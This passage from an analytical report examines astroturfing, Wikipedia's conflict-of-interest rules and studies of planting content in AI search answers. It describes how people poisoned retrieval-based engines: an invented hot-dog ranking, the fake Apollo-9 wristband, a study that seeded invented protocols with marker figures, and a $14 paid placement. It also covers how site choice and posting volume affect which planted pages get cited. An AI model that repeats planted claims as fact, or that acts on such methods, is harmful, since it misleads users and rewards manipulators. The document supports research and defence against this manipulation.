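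### Coordinated inauthentic behavior

Platforms have had to turn these concerns into rules that staff can apply. The best-known is the *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It defines the basic offence as deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups under common control that aims to mislead Meta or its users or to evade enforcement. "Coordinated inauthentic behavior" is the sophisticated version, in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators work to evade detection or appear authentic. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019), written by the company's head of cybersecurity policy, reported that the company had taken down more than 50 such networks in the previous year.

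Critics of such rules say they depend on vague judgements about who is authentic. Jakesch (2021), in *Trend Alert*, makes this complaint about Twitter's version, which banned coordination for "artificial engagement or amplification" but allowed people to coordinate in expressing support for a cause. In the Indian election campaigns that Jakesch studied, a political organisation gathered supporters and asked them to join planned pushes to make its topics trend. At least the occasional participants really did support the cause, so it's hard to say whether Twitter's rule banned what they did. Meta has admitted to the same difficulty. Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, refers to "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

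Meta responds to suspicions of political bias by saying that it enforces the policy "agnostic of content or ideology". The rule targets conduct, so forty fake accounts break it whether they promote a herbicide or campaign to protect bees. This is a good answer to the worry that a company will use the rule to silence opinions it dislikes, although staff still choose which networks to investigate. It doesn't answer the criticism that the rule is vague. The rule is reasonably clear when the account holder is invented, because whether a person exists is a matter of fact, but much less clear when real people post under instruction.

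The Zhanggong leak shows that this gap could be large. Of the 498 Weibo accounts that King and colleagues traced through the emails, 296 seemed to be genuine personal accounts, usually of government employees. Their owners posted about their children and sports teams, with the assigned messages mixed in. A rule about false identities would be hard to apply to these accounts, since the owners concealed only that some of their posts were assigned.

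An earlier version of Meta's policy listed deceiving people about the popularity of content among the banned practices. The current list omits this and covers deception about identity and origin, though other Meta rules may still deal with fake popularity. False popularity is the more direct threat to an answer engine, because an engine that counts pages can be wrong about how many people hold a view even if every author is real.

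### Three campaigns that aren't astroturfing

The fault in all these cases is pretended independence, which is different from coordination. Botanists at six universities might agree to publish their separate trials of a spray on the same day, and a reader would still get six pieces of evidence. Six bloggers who have never coordinated might all rely on one old leaflet, which makes them effectively one source. An engine should take the shared leaflet into account, but the bloggers have done nothing wrong, because manipulation requires deliberately getting others to count one source as many.

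A rough test for astroturfing is whether the campaign would still persuade people if everyone could see how it was organised. Some groups hide their coordination only for safety, as dissidents may, and their case would lose little force if readers knew about it. The volunteer with forty accounts would persuade almost no one if readers knew that one person was behind them all.

A wildlife charity might collect 10,000 signatures on a petition against spraying, with the charity's name at the top and the same text for everyone. The petition implies that 10,000 people agree with the text, which is true, and doesn't imply that each of them came up with the wording. The signatures add little to the charity's own research as evidence that sprays harm bees, because few signatories will have investigated the matter. They do count separately as evidence of public concern, though they reveal nothing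 about the people who declined to sign. If the charity instead sent its members 10,000 variations of the text to post on gardening forums as their own observations, it would be pretending to have witnesses. The Indian campaigns are harder to classify. Their supporters were real, but a list of trending topics suggests that interest arose spontaneously, and the organisers relied on readers believing that.

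Suppose fifty newspapers print the herbicide maker's press release. If they write "the company says", nobody is misrepresenting the source, and a careful reader will count one source. If each paper puts a reporter's name on it, readers will think that fifty journalists looked into the spray. The papers are then mostly to blame, unless the maker asked for the bylines. The reprints may still be evidence that the release is true. If an editor prints 90% of true releases and 45% of false ones, the odds that this one is true double when the editor prints it. But if the editors mostly rely on the same facts and the same checks, so that r is 0.9, all fifty reprints count as 1.1 sources.

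This kind of innocent duplication is common. Metales and colleagues took 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, which they consider a lower bound. They then classified 150 matching pairs, mostly with an AI assistant's help. Of the 123 that were real copies, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, and only 8 were press releases. An engine that counts every publication as a separate confirmation will therefore often overestimate the support for a claim, even when nobody has tried to manipulate it.

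A fan community is the hardest of the three. If a member of a forum for owners of a particular robot mower suggests that everybody post a review this weekend, the reviewers are real, unpaid and sincere, and unlike the petition's signers, each of them has used the product. Counting them as a single source because they belong to one forum would discard evidence. Shao and colleagues demonstrated the same mistake with reports that had a common source label but independent errors. When they instructed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source only once, both models' estimates got worse.

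The reviews still deserve somewhat less weight, because owners who hated the mower probably sold it and left the forum. More reviews from fans don't correct that bias. A reader who knows about the forum can allow for the bias, so the members do little wrong if they mention that they belong to it. It would be different if the organiser told them to leave that out and to spread their posts over a month so that nobody would notice. The members would then be posing as strangers to one another, even if each review was still honest.

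## Open campaigns to improve sources: Wikipedia, expert groups and hard cases

A charity's members might all edit the same Wikipedia pages about lawns in one week, using no fake identities and citing a good source for every edit, and they may improve every page. Wikipedia's volunteers regularly deal with such groups, and with companies that want their own entries changed. Over two decades, they have written probably the most detailed code anywhere for contributors with a stake in the subject. The code also affects AI answers, since Wikipedia was among the three sites that Google's AI summaries cited most in Pew's data. Publicists have noticed Wikipedia's influence on AI. *Wikipedia Decides Your AI Brand* (Torossian, 2026) calls Wikipedia a crucial source for AI citations and tells brands that their entries are often thin or outdated.

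### How Wikipedia treats people with a stake

Under Wikipedia's guideline *Conflict of interest*, as it stood in April 2024, people shouldn't edit in their own interests or in those of their employers, clients, friends or family. A conflict of interest comes from a person's position, so an employee of the herbicide maker has one when she edits the article on its spray, even if she is honest and fair. An employee of a rival has one too. A volunteer who fervently believes in salt as a weedkiller doesn't, because belief alone doesn't create a conflict of interest.

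This avoids the main weakness of a purpose test, since it is easier to establish who employs an editor than what she hopes to achieve. But it doesn't stop the volunteer's advice about salt, so Wikipedia has to rely on its content rules for that. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* summarises these rules: articles must be objective, use reliable third-party sources that readers can check, and contain no original research. The volunteer would therefore need a reliable source for his advice, and the university would have to publish its four new figures on dandelions somewhere else first.

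Anyone who edits Wikipedia for pay must name the employer, the client and any other relevant affiliation. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, added this rule to its terms of use after a 2013 investigation in which volunteers blocked more than 250 accounts linked to a firm called Wiki-PR. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline strongly discourages paid editors from editing the affected articles, even if they disclose their affiliations. They can propose changes on an article's public discussion page, known as its talk page, and leave the decision to an unconnected volunteer.

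A volunteer who reviews a paid editor's proposed text is supposed to be wary. She should search for independent sources instead of relying on the ones the editor supplies, check that nothing important is missing, and look for needless detail that might bury something negative. If she accepts the text, the article's edit history should name the person who proposed it.

Paid editors therefore disclose their interest mainly to the reviewer. Readers could find the disclosure too, but few would look. In 2012 a Munich court ruled that a company that edits Wikipedia to influence customers engages in covert advertising, because readers can't be expected to search talk pages for editors' affiliations. Someone who gets the article's contents through an answer engine is even less likely to look. An independent person's check of the text protects these readers, but only to the extent that the check is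 thorough. The guideline acknowledges that when a volunteer adds a large block of text on a company's behalf, the company has in effect ghostwritten its own article.

Wikipedia's rules on canvassing (alerting people to a discussion to sway its outcome) deal with a problem closer to astroturfing. Editors settle disputes by discussion, and though arguments are supposed to count for more than numbers, a crowd of new supporters can still change the result. Whether an alert is acceptable depends on how many people receive it, whether they lean to one side, how neutral its wording is, and whether it is public. The wildlife charity could post a neutral note on the page where editors of plant articles meet, but it couldn't email 5,000 members asking them to support its preferred wording, even though they are all real and sincere.

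### Edit drives and hired editors

Wikipedia welcomes many kinds of coordinated editing. At an edit-a-thon, a library or university gathers newcomers for a day to write about a neglected subject, such as women in chemistry. Museums and archives can pay a "Wikipedian in residence", who must disclose the role and avoid public relations work. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, has worked with Wikipedia's volunteer medical editors since 2014. Cochrane presumably wants its reviews cited, but the partnership is public, and other editors can remove a citation that doesn't belong.

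Organisers also have to check what their recruits write. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, a US charity that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, reports that its staff spot-checked new editors' citations to see whether the sources existed. During the first half of 2025, they found more and more text that looked AI-written.

Public relations firms have often coordinated in secret. In 2011 Wikipedia locked ten accounts it believed were linked to computers owned by the lobbying firm Bell Pottinger, according to The Independent's *The arms company, the oligarch and the ex-PM's sister-in-law*. In 2015 volunteers found 381 accounts run by a ring that extorted money from businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected.

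In the most recent large case, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in January 2026 that Portland Communications, a London PR firm, had hired middlemen to alter clients' Wikipedia pages without disclosing it. The clients included the state of Qatar. According to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, the alleged edits date from 2016 to 2024, and a company called Web3 Consulting made many of the earlier ones. Portland denies any relationship with that company.

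In *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, the Bureau objects to a post on X that cited its investigation as proof that Wikipedia was corrupt, and says the investigation actually showed how difficult undisclosed paid edits are to make. But The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026) reports that edits to the page on AGRA, an African farming programme, were reversed only after the Bureau's report. If those edits date from 2024 or before, they survived for at least a year. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), says small edits are effective because people hardly notice them. Both accounts of Wikipedia can be right, since it catches crude edits quickly but a patient firm may get away with subtle ones, and nobody knows how many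 such firms there are.

Enforcement is also limited by Wikipedia's ban on exposing an editor's identity, a rule that protects honest editors. Most people edit under pseudonyms, and the ban takes precedence over the conflict-of-interest guideline, so a volunteer who recognises a publicist behind an account can't simply announce the name.

### What honest additions do outside Wikipedia

Two randomised experiments show that accurate additions to Wikipedia can change what people do outside it. For *Wikipedia Matters*, Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues (2020) selected 60 Spanish cities with articles in the Dutch, French, German and Italian editions. In August 2014 they expanded each city's article in two of the four languages, chosen at random. They typically added a photo and about 2,000 characters on sights and culture, mostly translated from the Spanish edition. Spanish hotels must record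 where guests live, so the researchers could check, for example, whether German visitors to a city increased relative to French ones when its German article had been expanded and its French one had not.

During the tourist season, the additions raised hotel nights by about 9%. The gain was about 33% where the article had been very short, while longer articles showed no effect. Views of the expanded articles rose by about 11% while Google searches for the cities didn't change, which suggests that the new text worked mainly by attracting more readers. By a rough calculation, two paragraphs could bring a city 160,000 euros a year.

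Dutch editors deleted every addition within 24 hours, so the main results leave out the Dutch pages. In the other three languages, 93% of the added text was still there after about four months.

Some of the extra guests probably came at the expense of other Spanish cities, though the experiment couldn't show how many. A hotelier in one of those cities might feel cheated, but he would have little reason to object to the text, which was accurate as far as anyone knows. His remedy is to have his own city's article improved, which he should request on the talk page because he has a conflict of interest. A strict purpose test is hard to apply to the experiment, because the researchers edited to see whether they could shift bookings. A hotel association with the same aim could have posted the same paragraphs, presumably with the same effect.

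For *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley commissioned PhD students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. They posted a random half, nearly all in January 2015, and held back the rest. They then compared the articles with papers in 50 leading chemistry journals using cosine similarity, which compares texts by their word counts and gives extra weight to rare words. Scores range from 0% for texts with no words in common to 100% for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

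Chemists move on to new subjects, so over time their papers resemble any fixed text less. Similarity to the withheld articles fell by 0.0255 percentage points, while similarity to the posted ones rose by 0.0075. The estimated effect of posting is the difference between these changes:

0.0075 − (−0.0255) = 0.033 percentage points

Average similarity was only about 1.5% initially, and most of the effect was in papers close to an article's topic. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. They scaled this figure up from 41 papers in the journals of one publisher, Elsevier, assuming that authors elsewhere reacted in the same way. They also ran the experiment with 45 articles on econometrics, but these attracted too few readers to test.

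Papers cited in the posted articles later received 91% more citations than papers cited in the withheld articles. That result is less certain, because it was significant in two of the statistical models but not in a simpler one. Still, it gives academics a motive to add their own work to Wikipedia. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline allows this within reason, but considers it a form of spam to add many references to one's own publications and none to anyone else's.

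So evidence that a campaign changed people's behaviour doesn't show that it was manipulative. The tourism result also shows that influence takes the least effort on subjects hardly anyone has written about. Honest contributors can do the most good there, though it is probably also where dishonest ones can do the most harm.

### Six hard cases

The table shows how six kinds of open or partly open influence do on the four tests. A case passes the independence test if the people behind it don't pretend to be more numerous than they are.

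| Case | Quality | Purpose | Disclosure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital corrects a wrong dose | Passes if a published source confirms the dose | Passes | Fails if the hospital hides its role | Passes |
| A company fixes an error about itself | Passes for each error it fixes | Doubtful, since it wants to look better | Passes if it asks openly | Passes |
| A company ranks itself first in its own list | Mixed: the facts may help, but the ranking doesn't | Fails | Passes for readers who open the page | Passes |
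| An advocacy group fills a neglected topic | Passes if it covers contrary evidence | Mixed: it wants to inform and persuade | Passes if signed | Passes, but it may be the only voice |
| A research group publishes thousands of AI-assisted reference articles | Depends on how well people check them | Mixed | Passes if every page states the group's views and its use of AI | Doubtful: many pages, one origin |
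| People write openly in order to be read by AIs | Depends on whether a human would learn the same things | Fails a strict test | Passes on the page, but the answer may drop the name | Passes unless they repeat themselves under other names |

Suppose an article gives ten times the correct dose of a children's painkiller, and a hospital pharmacist fixes it from an account that doesn't mention the hospital. The edit fails the disclosure test, but its quality should outweigh that. Anyone can compare the new figure with the official leaflet, so readers don't have to trust the pharmacist and lose little by not knowing who she is. This reasoning applies only because a published source gives the correct dose. If two medical bodies recommend different doses and the hospital replaces one with the other, it has taken a side in a dispute. In that case, the article should give both doses, and the hospital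 should say who it is.

**The company's own entry.** Suppose the herbicide maker's Wikipedia article confuses it with a similarly named firm that a court fined for pollution. The company is entitled to have this corrected, even though its motive is selfish. Wikipedia lets people correct defamation or serious errors about themselves directly, provided they then alert other volunteers. But a company is more likely to notice the errors that damage it. If the article contains five errors that flatter the company and five that damage it, the company might correct only the damaging ones, truthfully and with sources. Each edit passes the quality test because it removes an error, but the five remaining errors all favour the company.

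The company should therefore seek corrections openly. If it requests them on the article's talk page, a volunteer knows to look for errors that flatter the company too, whereas nobody has a reason to check the rest of the article if an anonymous account fixes the same five errors. Most of the web has no volunteers to review such requests, so the best the company can do there is write to the publisher under its own name.

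**The self-ranking list.** A weedkiller company that puts itself at the top of its own "best of" list deceives few people who open the page. The list may also contain accurate prices and ingredients for its rivals' products. But the ranking, like a paid blogger's praise, is no evidence that the spray is good. Publishing the list is acceptable because the company's name is on it, and an engine may use the prices, but it shouldn't treat the ranking as a recommendation. Google's AI answers already seemed to follow this approach in Ray's count of such lists. A stated method would strengthen the list only if the company had followed it. If the page claims that staff tested twelve sprays and they tested none, it fails on quality even though the company signed it.

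**The neglected topic.** Suppose the wildlife charity writes the only detailed page on how lawn sprays affect solitary bees. It signs the page and cites sound studies, but it also wants gardeners to stop spraying. On Wikipedia it would probably have a conflict of interest, because the guideline warns people against editing in areas where they campaign. Rejecting the page for that reason would leave gardeners without detailed information on the subject, and the people who know most about a neglected subject are often those who care about it.

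The page should be judged on how well it treats evidence against its own side. A one-sided page does less harm beside pages that argue the other side, but here an engine may build its whole answer from the charity's page. The fewer other pages there are, the more responsibility the charity has for balance. This holds the charity to a higher standard than the herbicide maker, whose product pages compete with hundreds of others, because the charity has far more influence over the answer.

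The hardest case is a group of ecologists who oppose lawn herbicides and use AI to help write 3,000 reference articles on weeds, soils and insects. They publish everything on one site, explain on each page how they used AI, and state their position on herbicides. If Google questioned their purpose under its rule on scaled content, they would sincerely reply that they want people to have good information, which they believe includes information about the harm herbicides do.

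Quality depends largely on checking. If a specialist spends two hours on each article, 3,000 articles take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. If the group skips this checking and 2% of the articles contain a serious error, 60 pages will mislead people. The errors may also share a bias, because the same model drafted every article and the same people chose its instructions.

The group couldn't put these articles on the English Wikipedia, however accurate they were. *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (404 Media) reports that the site's volunteers accepted a policy on March 20, 2026, against using language models to generate or rewrite articles, after problems with such text had begun to overwhelm editors. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) notes that editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing,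 if the model adds no content and a person reviews the result. Unlike Google's rule, this one depends on how people produce the text, which makes sense for a site where volunteers must check other people's work. That reason applies less to a group that checks its own work on its own site.

If the pages are well checked, how to treat the collection should depend on how independent they are of one another. One group with one outlook wrote all 3,000, so 30 pages that share a judgement about herbicides shouldn't count as 30 opinions. The group can make this easy to see by keeping everything under one name and one address, linking to its critics, and publishing corrections. Spreading the same articles over 50 sites with unrelated names would be manipulation, even if the group didn't change a word. But the group might reasonably resent a demand to publish less. Many subjects have no reference work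 because nobody could afford to write one, and an open reference work with a known slant is usually better than none.

### Writing in order to be read by AIs

Some authors, including the economist Tyler Cowen and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, now say openly that they write partly for AI readers. They hope that models will absorb their ideas in training or find them in a search, and pass them on.

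There is a good case for writing with AI systems in mind. Like the wildlife charity, an author may reach most people only through an AI's answer. Those answers also depend on what people have written down. A retired groundskeeper may know more about clover than anyone online, but an engine can't use what he has never written. Writing it down fills a gap in the record, and he needn't wait for someone to ask. Writing for a machine that may retrieve only one passage can also encourage good habits, such as defining terms, stating how sure one is, and putting the source beside the claim.

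One objection is that this rewards whoever writes the most. The groundskeeper might manage ten pages in a winter, while a company with a language model can publish ten thousand. But if people like him stayed silent, the company's share would only grow. Another objection, which seems stronger, is that the author's openness may not reach the user. A model can repeat an idea years after learning it in training, without a name or a link, so an author who signs every page can still influence people who have no way of knowing where the idea came from. It is hard to call this the author's deception, because the author can't prevent it, but a signature protects readers of the page better than it protects users of the model.

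Openness about the aim isn't enough either, since a seller could openly publish text that sways a ranking for no good reason. A more useful check is to remove everything that would be pointless to a human reader. This would leave the groundskeeper's observations about clover, his definitions and his sources, but remove a sentence telling AI systems to describe his view as the consensus, as well as the fortieth restatement of the same point on a new page. If he holds a minority view, he could instead tell any reader, human or machine, that most botanists disagree with him, and link to their best paper.

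## How far paid and planted content reaches AI answers

The herbicide maker's twenty articles can't mislead anyone until an engine finds them and uses what they claim. Many GEO experiments give pages directly to a model, so they don't test whether an engine would find them. In 2026 a BBC reporter, a research group in Shanghai and another in the United States examined live engines. Planted content does reach AI answers, but much less predictably than its sellers promise.

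### Hot dogs and a smartwatch

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing 7.5 hot dogs eaten at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. The others were a mix of invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to appear. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Ray, the search consultant, had told him companies were steering AI answers just by publishing such lists about themselves, and he wanted to see whether it was that easy.

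Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were giving Germain's ranking to people who asked. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google repeated it almost word for word in its Gemini app and in AI Overviews, while Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim. Germain also wrote a list of imaginary traffic police who excel at Hula-Hooping. When his interviewer at Scientific American searched for it during the recording, an AI Overview described two of the officers.

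The hoax showed that a planted claim can reach AI answers, but it's weak evidence of how often that happens. Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating reporters, so an engine that searched for them had only one page to use and could either repeat it or say that one page wasn't enough. When Gizmodo checked later, however, Google's overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT offered hypothetical champions and, when pressed, dismissed Germain's title as the product of a single misleading or humorous source. By then the BBC had published his account of the hoax, so it's unclear whether the companies had fixed anything or the engines had found that account. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

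Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article naming herself the winner of another contest, but the engine she tried still named Germain. Germain suspects that his BBC article and a few blog posts had strengthened his position, even though the BBC article called the claim false. One failed attempt isn't enough to establish that debunking a claim can reinforce it.

Other examples involve commercial promotion and alleged fraud. Gizmodo relays Germain's finding that AI answers described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects", and that answers about hair transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts came directly from promotional press releases. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) connects this reporting with Google's change to its spam policy in May. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports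 an FBI allegation that an Oregon man planted material to make Google's overviews present him as an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Manipulation can also work on topics that already have other content. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

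A similar test produced the nonexistent smart wristband in the Chinese consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026. An industry insider working with the state broadcaster's reporters used commercial GEO software to promote it as the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two mainstream models began recommending it within hours of more than a dozen articles being uploaded. *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that this happened within days. China Media Project (2026) describes one chatbot recommending the wristband within hours and several doing so three days later, which would roughly reconcile the two accounts.

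ByteDance responded that such systems hadn't affected its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said they hadn't affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model, which may be true, but a model can reason well from false pages and still give a false answer. China Media Project stresses that the demonstration was staged and belonged to a wider state-media campaign about "AI poisoning", with political as well as consumer-protection aims. The staging doesn't mean the result was false, but a broadcaster that wants to alarm its viewers has no reason to show failed attempts, and without those we can't estimate how often planting works.

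### Open sites among the most cited

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai first examined which websites AI search engines cite and how hard it is for a stranger to publish on them. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to each of ten engines, once each. The questions covered products, technical documentation, news and matters of opinion, and were split about evenly between Chinese and English. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites.

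Some engines relied heavily on a few sites. Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, took 70.8% of its citations from its twenty most-cited sites, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek, another Chinese engine. Ownership also seems to matter. Baidu's own sites supplied 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly fourteen times their share on the other engines. ByteDance's sites were about as prominent in the answers of its assistant, Doubao. The companies might be favouring their own sites, or might find them easier to index.

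In April, Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites, and to post up to twenty harmless items from each account. On 15 of the platforms, the barriers to both joining and posting were low or medium. On 18, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. The exceptions included Reddit, which restricts new accounts and deletes many posts, and Yahoo, which accepts articles only from media partners.

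These figures describe whole sites, so they don't show how many citations led to pages by unknown account holders. Almost anyone can post on YouTube, for example, but a cited video may come from a university. The figures do show that a platform's decision to host a post is separate from an engine's decision to cite it. The platform checks the post against its own rules, perhaps in a few minutes, and the engine may then present it as evidence to someone who has never heard of the platform.

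### Planting an invented protocol

The group then published 27 articles of its own on nine platforms, covering three topics. Two were invented, a keyboard and the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a method for preventing bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks. The third was a real dispute over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up names or figures as markers, such as a 94.7% reduction in bubbles. None of the markers had appeared in the engines' earlier answers or in web searches, so any that later turned up in an answer had almost certainly come from the planted text.

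Eight of the ten engines cited an article on the protocol within seven days. Doubao cited one on the first day, a month after ByteDance had said that GEO systems didn't affect it. DeepSeek and Qwen never cited one.

Across all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker. Of the 176 answers that cited a planted article, 129 were about the protocol, 31 about the keyboard and 16 about programmers. Only three engines cited the keyboard articles, and only three cited the articles on programmers.

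Liu and colleagues also give a second set of rates, which start on the day an engine first cited an article on the topic and leave out engines that never did:

| Topic | Answers citing a planted article | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Real dispute about programmers | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These rates are higher because they count only answers after an engine's first citation, which leaves out many of the failures. They are useful mainly for distinguishing citation from repetition. Perplexity cited the protocol articles in 37.1% of these answers but never used a marker, while Doubao used one in 65.7%. A marketing agency that counts citations would report success on both engines, even though readers of Perplexity's answers would have seen none of the invented figures.

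Of the three topics, the dispute about programmers is the closest to an ordinary question, and planting worked worst there. The group suggests that existing discussion dilutes the effect of new articles, but the topics also differed in subject and in the type of question asked, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. No one tested whether readers believed the answers.

A second round tested ten more invented topics, including a toy, a soymilk shop and a theme park, with three posts for each. Nine of the topics appeared in answers, and 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a post. No engine cited or described the tenth, an aroma storage box, during the week, apparently because the engines misread its name. DeepSeek cited no posts on any of the ten topics, but this is hard to interpret because an engine that is slow to index new pages would also look resistant in a seven-day test.

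The group deleted the first 27 articles after eleven days and kept asking questions. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted protocol articles on the fifteenth day, when the measurements ended. Deleting a false page therefore doesn't immediately remove it from AI answers. The same delay presumably applies when a university corrects a mistake in its lawn guide.

### The choice of site and the number of posts

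To compare the effects of site and volume, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but took opposite views of the destination. One went on a site that engines had often cited in March, the other on a site they had rarely or never cited.

In all five pairs, the article on the frequently cited site appeared in answers first. The researchers then added more posts to the rarely cited site until an engine cited it. The most successful of these sites needed twenty posts. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week.

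The effect went in the same direction in all five pairs, but this doesn't show that one post on a favoured site has as much effect as twenty elsewhere. Five pairs is a small sample, and each involved a different place and a different combination of sites. The first article was also presumably still online when the later posts were meant to displace it.

Either of two differences could explain why the forty posts were ignored when Germain succeeded on his own website. His site belonged to an established journalist, and his subject had no competition, whereas the destinations are real places that other people have written about.

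Volume had some effect on a site that engines already favoured. The group invented six pieces of futuristic equipment and published between 1 and 20 articles about each on the same site. Citations across the ten engines rose with every step:

| Articles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

Twenty times as many articles came with about five times as many citations, so citations per article fell from 24 to 6.4. This association is shaky because each article count comes from a different invention. A backpack with one article might have attracted fewer citations than a brain chip with twenty for reasons unrelated to the number of articles. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles at any volume.

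### Fourteen dollars

Liu and colleagues also found 13 companies advertising help with visibility in AI answers, and paid one of them $14 to promote a nonexistent imaging technique called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of these posts, and its answer included the invented details.

This is good evidence that a cheap service can get a client's claims into an AI answer, because the researchers could trace the whole chain from payment to answer. It doesn't show how often such services succeed, since they made one purchase, on a topic with no competing pages, and confirmed one citation on one engine. A real weedkiller brand would compete with hundreds of established pages and might get nothing even if it spent much more than $14.

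The advertised prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. China Media Project mentions one vendor that told the state broadcaster it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could guarantee a place in the top three on any AI platform. Finding out whether such promises hold for real brands in real markets requires studying what vendors already do, because experiments that plant invented content can't show this.

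### Following a network through its clients

Tang and colleagues started by mapping a network of accounts that publish promotional articles, then checked whether AI engines cited them. The accounts don't disclose that they are connected, but each article has to name the client. Accounts that write about the same obscure brand on the same day are probably connected, since unconnected people rarely do that.

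The researchers began by ordering two articles about a fictitious company, which gave them two accounts that definitely published for money. They collected the other articles on those accounts, had a language model pick out likely client names from the titles, and discarded names too common to be informative. They then searched for the remaining names on three Chinese platforms: Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, Baidu's self-publishing platform Baijiahao, and 360kuai. Each new account they accepted could supply more names. They accepted an account if it had been active since the start of 2025 and did at least one of three things:

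- It published for two or more of the clients.
- It used the same or a very similar title as another account for the same client.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

This brought in 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected the articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 accounts with 466,357 apparent placements. Nearly all the placements for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary things such as bicycles, cosmetics, supplements and exam courses, rather than the gambling and counterfeit goods common in older search spam.

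To test the rule, someone who didn't know its decisions read the complete article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts and judged 65 to be in the network and 7 to be ordinary. The rule had accepted 60 of the network accounts and 5 of the ordinary ones. Its precision (the share of accepted accounts that were in the network) and its recall (the share of network accounts that it accepted) were both 60/65, or 92.3%.

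Those figures are only weakly reassuring, because a rule that accepted all 72 accounts would have had a precision of 65/72, or 90.3%, and perfect recall. An honest blogger would care more about how often the rule wrongly accepts ordinary accounts, and it accepted five of the seven in this sample. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven is too few to conclude much. In the full search, the rule did reject 1,177 of the 3,574 active Bilibili accounts it was applied to.

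The number of placements is also inferred. Only the two articles the researchers ordered are known to be paid. About 11% of the rest name an identified client in the title, and the others count as placements because of their format, a text classifier's output or the account's history. A person who checked 153 of them agreed with 89% of the labels, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

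The timing of the posts is stronger evidence of coordination. For each client, Tang and colleagues calculated how often, when one account posted about the client in a given week, another account did too. On Bilibili the median was 61.5%, and it fell to 29.4% when they randomly shifted each account's posting dates. Accounts could qualify for the network by posting on the same day, which could have made the comparison circular, but the pattern held when they removed accounts that had qualified only that way. It was weaker on Baijiahao and disappeared on 360kuai after they corrected for testing many clients at once.

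Copying between platforms was even more regular. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts that repeatedly used the same titles on different platforms, and the typical copy within these pairs appeared 32 minutes after the original. One title, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts. These patterns don't show who ran the accounts or whether one company ran them all.

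The median Bilibili account in the network had nine followers, so the network's articles must have depended mostly on search engines and AI to reach people.

### After the broadcast

The March broadcast used ranked lists as its main example, and the network's titles changed afterwards. Among the main group of Bilibili accounts, the share of placements with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with a title phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

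One bicycle brand, the subject of 1,185 placements by 188 accounts, kept its rankings through the summer, then lost most of them within days in early September. Many of the new articles claimed to correct misleading rankings or AI answers, then gave the brand's "real" standing.

Tang and colleagues point out that the switch coincided with the regulator's September bulletin, but they can't link the two with their data. They also can't tell from titles whether the accounts were trying to evade detection or the client had ordered something different. Accounts active both before and after the broadcast changed less than the totals did, and the median account hardly changed. Whatever the reason for the switch, a filter built in March to catch top-ten lists would have missed much of the network's output by autumn.

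### Three ways to count the network's share

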